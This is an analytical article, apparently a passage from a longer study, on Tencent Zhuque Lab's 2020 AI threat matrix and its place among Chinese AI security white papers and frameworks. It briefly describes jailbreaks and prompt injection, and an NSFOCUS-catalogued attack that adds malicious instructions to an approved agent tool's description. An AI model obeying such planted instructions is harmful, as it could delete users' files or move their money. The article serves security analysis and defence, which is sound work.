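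Other gaps reflect the matrix's age. It has no entry for jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that a language model breaks its own rules, or for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Both are now standard concerns. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the contents page of a current threat catalogue, has headings for protection against prompt injection and for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Tencent Zhuque Lab itself now warns of prompt injection, jailbreaks and the abuse of tools.

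These attacks fit poorly under adversarial examples, although both use an input to make a model misbehave. The Tencent report's definition requires a change that people can't notice, whereas a jailbreak can be in plain language, and the defences for images are hard to apply to text. The consequences column is also too narrow, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction can delete files or send money.

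## Where does it stand in Chinese AI security discussion, and how was it received?

The matrix's Chinese title uses the word 安全 (*anquan*), which can mean either "safety" or "security". People who write about AI in English usually use "security" for protection against attackers and "safety" for preventing harm more broadly, including harm that nobody intended. *Anquan* covers both a driverless car that misreads a stop sign because someone put stickers on it (a security problem) and one that misreads the sign because of fog (a safety problem).

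Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English version of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* by TC260, China's national committee for information security standards. In a note, the translator prefers "security" for most of the text and defaults to it where the right word is debatable. Tencent's own English is less consistent. *AISecMatrix* says software bugs threaten "the integral safety of AI systems", although the passage is about hacking.

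Chinese writers can be more exact by adding another term. The 2023 *AI 安全白皮书* ("AI Security White Paper"), from the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, separates 内生安全 (inherent or endogenous security) from 衍生安全 (derivative security). Inherent security concerns weaknesses that keep an AI system from doing its job, while derivative security concerns harm the system causes elsewhere, through its flaws or through misuse. The table below applies the distinction to four cases.

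| Case | Category | In Tencent's matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons the training data of a face-recognition model | Inherent | Yes |
| Noisy or unbalanced data makes a model unreliable, with no attacker involved | Inherent | No |
| A care robot moves unexpectedly and injures the person it looks after | Derivative | No |
| A fraudster uses a working language model to write phishing messages | Derivative | No |

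Tencent's matrix is therefore at the security end of *anquan*, and it covers only the part of inherent security that involves an attacker.

### Chinese white papers before and after the matrix

Tencent released the matrix as other Chinese publications on AI security were appearing, several of them much broader. One of the earliest came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The excerpts translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) cover ethics as well as security and trace public concern about AI to Isaac Asimov's 1942 laws of robotics.

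The TC260 white paper is closer to Tencent's subject because it focuses mainly on the security of AI itself. It is dated October 2019, but the committee officially released it on 27 December, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards. It was meant to identify which standards China needed. It covers the hidden dangers of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, as well as the abuse of AI, which Tencent later left out of its matrix.

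Tencent was already part of the Chinese AI security discussion. It was one of the 29 organisations, along with the security company NSFOCUS, that wrote the country's main document on the subject. An appendix describes how nine organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and IBM, handled AI security in practice, but Tencent isn't one of them.

Interest grew in 2020. That May, the Chinese government made AI part of its "new infrastructure" policy, and Wei and colleagues count 25 provinces and cities that responded with investment plans totalling over 30 trillion yuan. They also searched for papers on AI security risks and found 3,170 from 2010 and 28,700 from 2019. Search engine counts are rough, but an engineer clearly could not have kept up with the research without a guide.

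Two more guides appeared in December 2020. Zhejiang University and Ant Group's *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper (2020)* is nearly 60,000 words long and sorts threats by whether they affect models, data or the systems that host them. It also weighs the strengths and weaknesses of recent research for different kinds of attacker, which Tencent's report rarely does. The work took nearly a year, so it probably began months before Tencent released its matrix. The two reports overlap in subject, but neither team needed the other's work to produce its own.

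### The CAICT framework

The other December publication was the AI Security Framework by Wei and colleagues. CAICT led the work under the guidance of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau. The other participants were Tencent, Baidu, the security company 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Like Tencent's matrix, the framework follows a system through its life, but it begins earlier and ends later. Its eight stages come from a project of the International Organization for Standardization:

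- initial planning
- design and development
- verification
- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- continuous validation
- re-evaluation
- retirement.

Tencent's table does not include the planning-stage risk that a company chooses a purpose that breaks the law or offends social ethics. It also omits the risk that the company fails to delete everything at retirement and leaks personal data.

Wei and colleagues' framework is less detailed about attacks than Tencent's matrix. It lists adversarial examples, backdoors, model stealing and several privacy attacks together under operation and monitoring. Tencent's separate entries for backdoors are more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to check.

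The framework is stronger on what a company should do. It sets out five levels of defensive capability, adapted from a 2015 scale for ordinary computer security by Robert M. Lee of the SANS Institute, a training organisation.

| Level | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture security | Builds protection into the system | Trains the model on adversarial examples |
| Passive defence | Adds fixed protection around the system | Runs a detector that checks inputs for tampering |
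| Active defence | Has specialists watch the system and respond | Investigates a data leak and restores service |
| Threat intelligence | Collects and uses information about threats | Updates its defences after learning of a new attack |
| Counter-attack | Traces attackers and responds within the law | Takes legal action against a culprit |

Each level is harder to reach than the one before and returns less for the money, so a company should begin with architecture security. Most of Tencent's advice would fall under architecture security or passive defence, but Tencent does not set any such order of priority. Wei and colleagues believed that existing technology could support only these two levels and that the other three needed more research.

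They also limit the framework to inherent security and leave misuse mainly to laws and regulators. Within that limit, they include goals that have little to do with attackers, such as fair decisions and explainable behaviour. A lending model that discriminates because of unbalanced training data would fail to meet their fairness goal, but Tencent's matrix would not cover it.

### Why did CAICT say that no framework existed?

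Wei and colleagues justify their work by saying that nobody in the world had yet proposed an AI security framework. They don't mention Tencent's matrix in their survey of the field or in the chapter on their own framework. This is surprising, because Tencent was a co-author and had publicly called its matrix the industry's first.

Wei and colleagues may have meant something narrower by "framework". They wanted a guide that joined goals, defensive capabilities, technology and management, whereas Tencent had published a catalogue of attacks with tips. This reading would also explain why they passed over the table that Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020, which Microsoft called "a framework that systematically organizes the techniques" of attackers. But they don't discuss attack tables or explain why such tables wouldn't count as frameworks.

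The omission may also have been an oversight. The document names 27 individual contributors, and none of the six Tencent AI Lab researchers is among them. Some of the Zhuque Lab staff could be, since the Tencent report gives only their account names. But the CAICT team knew other Tencent work well enough to credit the company with the XCon backdoor demonstration and with finding the first security flaw in TensorFlow. Both credits are in a table of Chinese achievements in particular research topics, and a catalogue of the whole field would not clearly fit any of its rows.

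Timing is a weaker explanation, because Wei and colleagues ran their literature search on 20 November 2020, about a month after the Microsoft and MITRE release and probably longer after Tencent's. They could still have written the claim earlier and left it unchanged.

They also had a motive to describe the field as empty, because it made their own contribution look more important. Tencent had the same motive when it called its matrix the first. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. But the omission suggests that in late 2020 Chinese authors did not yet feel obliged to cite the matrix, even when they worked with Tencent.

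### The national governance framework

China's later official guidance is much broader than Tencent's matrix. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed a year later. In the English text of version 1.0 in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), the word *anquan* is rendered as "safety" in the title and as "security" in an opening principle that calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

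The document is meant to build agreement among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals. It is written for a much wider readership than Tencent's matrix, with guidelines for both ordinary users and users in key areas.

Version 1.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Tencent's matrix fits in the first group, which includes data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft. The risks from use include disinformation, crime, discrimination and loss of human control over AI. A company could defend against every attack in the matrix without addressing most of these. Version 2.0 adds a separate group for wider effects on society.

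### Promotion and press coverage

There is little evidence of how people received the matrix, and much of it comes from Tencent. Tencent Tech's launch article praises the matrix as highly practical, and BestHub's copy of that article isn't an independent assessment. The article shows that Tencent wanted attention for the matrix, but not whether anyone else found it useful.

There are no known independent news reports of the launch. Some may have been missed, because many Chinese technology outlets publish on WeChat, which outside search engines cover poorly.

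### Have later authors used it?

Several later Chinese works resemble the matrix. *Machine Learning Security Analysis Framework Based on Threat Matrix* (2023), a conference paper, is the closest in form. It arranges attacks and defences by the main stages of the machine-learning life cycle, much as Tencent's report does. But its abstract doesn't credit any earlier matrix, and the name of Microsoft and MITRE's table also includes "threat matrix", so it's unclear whether the paper draws on Tencent's matrix, Microsoft and MITRE's, both or neither.

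The white paper by CSA Greater China Region is a better test of the matrix's standing, because it surveys the field at length and students use it as the official study book for the group's AI security certificate. It describes Tencent's platform for federated training but doesn't mention the matrix in its chapters on inherent security, regulation and protective technology. For an overview of attacks on machine learning, it reproduces the 2023 top-ten list from OWASP, an international software security group.

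The same white paper lists dozens of Chinese standards and drafts related to AI security, and none of their titles mentions the matrix. This is weak evidence, since a standard could use Tencent's categories without mentioning them in its title. Tencent is also not among the 15 organisations that contributed to the white paper, so nobody from the company was there to suggest the matrix.

NSFOCUS also has a matrix, the AI LLM Risk Threat Matrix, which it proposed in 2024 and expanded with 14 new risks in January 2026. It covers infrastructure, data, models, applications and identity across training, deployment and use (NSFOCUS, 2026). Half of the new risks concern applications. In one of them, which Tencent's 2020 table doesn't include, an attacker offers a harmless tool for an AI agent, waits until the user has approved it, and then adds malicious instructions to the tool's description.

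NSFOCUS doesn't mention Tencent in its announcement. Both companies had helped write the 2019 white paper, so NSFOCUS may well have known of the earlier matrix, but a security company could easily develop a similar table from ATT&CK or ATLAS. NSFOCUS released the 2026 version of its matrix at the launch of three new products for securing agents. Like Tencent's, the matrix was partly a way to advertise the company's expertise.

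By 2025, neither Tencent's matrix nor any other system seems to have become the accepted reference among Chinese researchers for classifying the risks of language models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk Analysis and Response Strategies for Large Language Models"), complained that existing classifications were fragmented. They proposed their own, which separates inherent security from the security of applications and rates each risk as high, medium or low.

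It is unclear how many academic papers cite the matrix, or whether MITRE or Western analysts have discussed it. GitHub stars and copies would be a poor substitute for citations because they show that people noticed a project, not that they applied it. The best evidence of practical use would be a company's published review of its own systems against the matrix. No such review has come to light, though companies rarely publish their security reviews.

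### What Zhuque Lab did next

Zhuque Lab's later work in the field is mostly about testing. The lab contributed to Tencent's 2024 report on the security and ethics of large models, and it has written a book, *AI Security: Technology and Practice*. Its main tool is A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), a free program that simulates attacks on an AI system and reports weaknesses. The lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) notes that researchers had published more than 700 papers on jailbreaks by that July. It presents A.I.G as a way for companies to test for jailbreaks and for flaws in their AI infrastructure and in MCP tools.

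Some of this work continues themes from the matrix. In February 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab warned that flaws in software for running DeepSeek's models locally could let attackers hijack a victim's computing power, as the Kubeflow attackers did in June 2020. In April, the lab reported on a scan of 50,000 "skills", the add-ons that give agents new abilities. Installing a stranger's skill carries much the same risk as loading a stranger's model file, which the matrix covered under supply-chain attacks.

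In June 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab released a set of security drills that go beyond the 2020 matrix. Developers can run them on an agent before launch to test for threats such as prompt injection. The lab doesn't present the drills as an extension of the matrix, so the only link is that the same lab made both.

Tencent Zhuque Lab's website still lists an "AI Threat Matrix" beside A.I.G and a detector for AI-generated content. The lab claims the matrix is the world's first but cites no outside recognition for it, whereas it notes that A.I.G was included in the Black Hat security conference's tool showcase and recommended by DeepSeek.

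There is no sign that Tencent ever revised the table. In November 2025, the English text of *AISecMatrix* still had no references from after 2020, although Tencent could have changed the table or the Chinese edition without updating the references.
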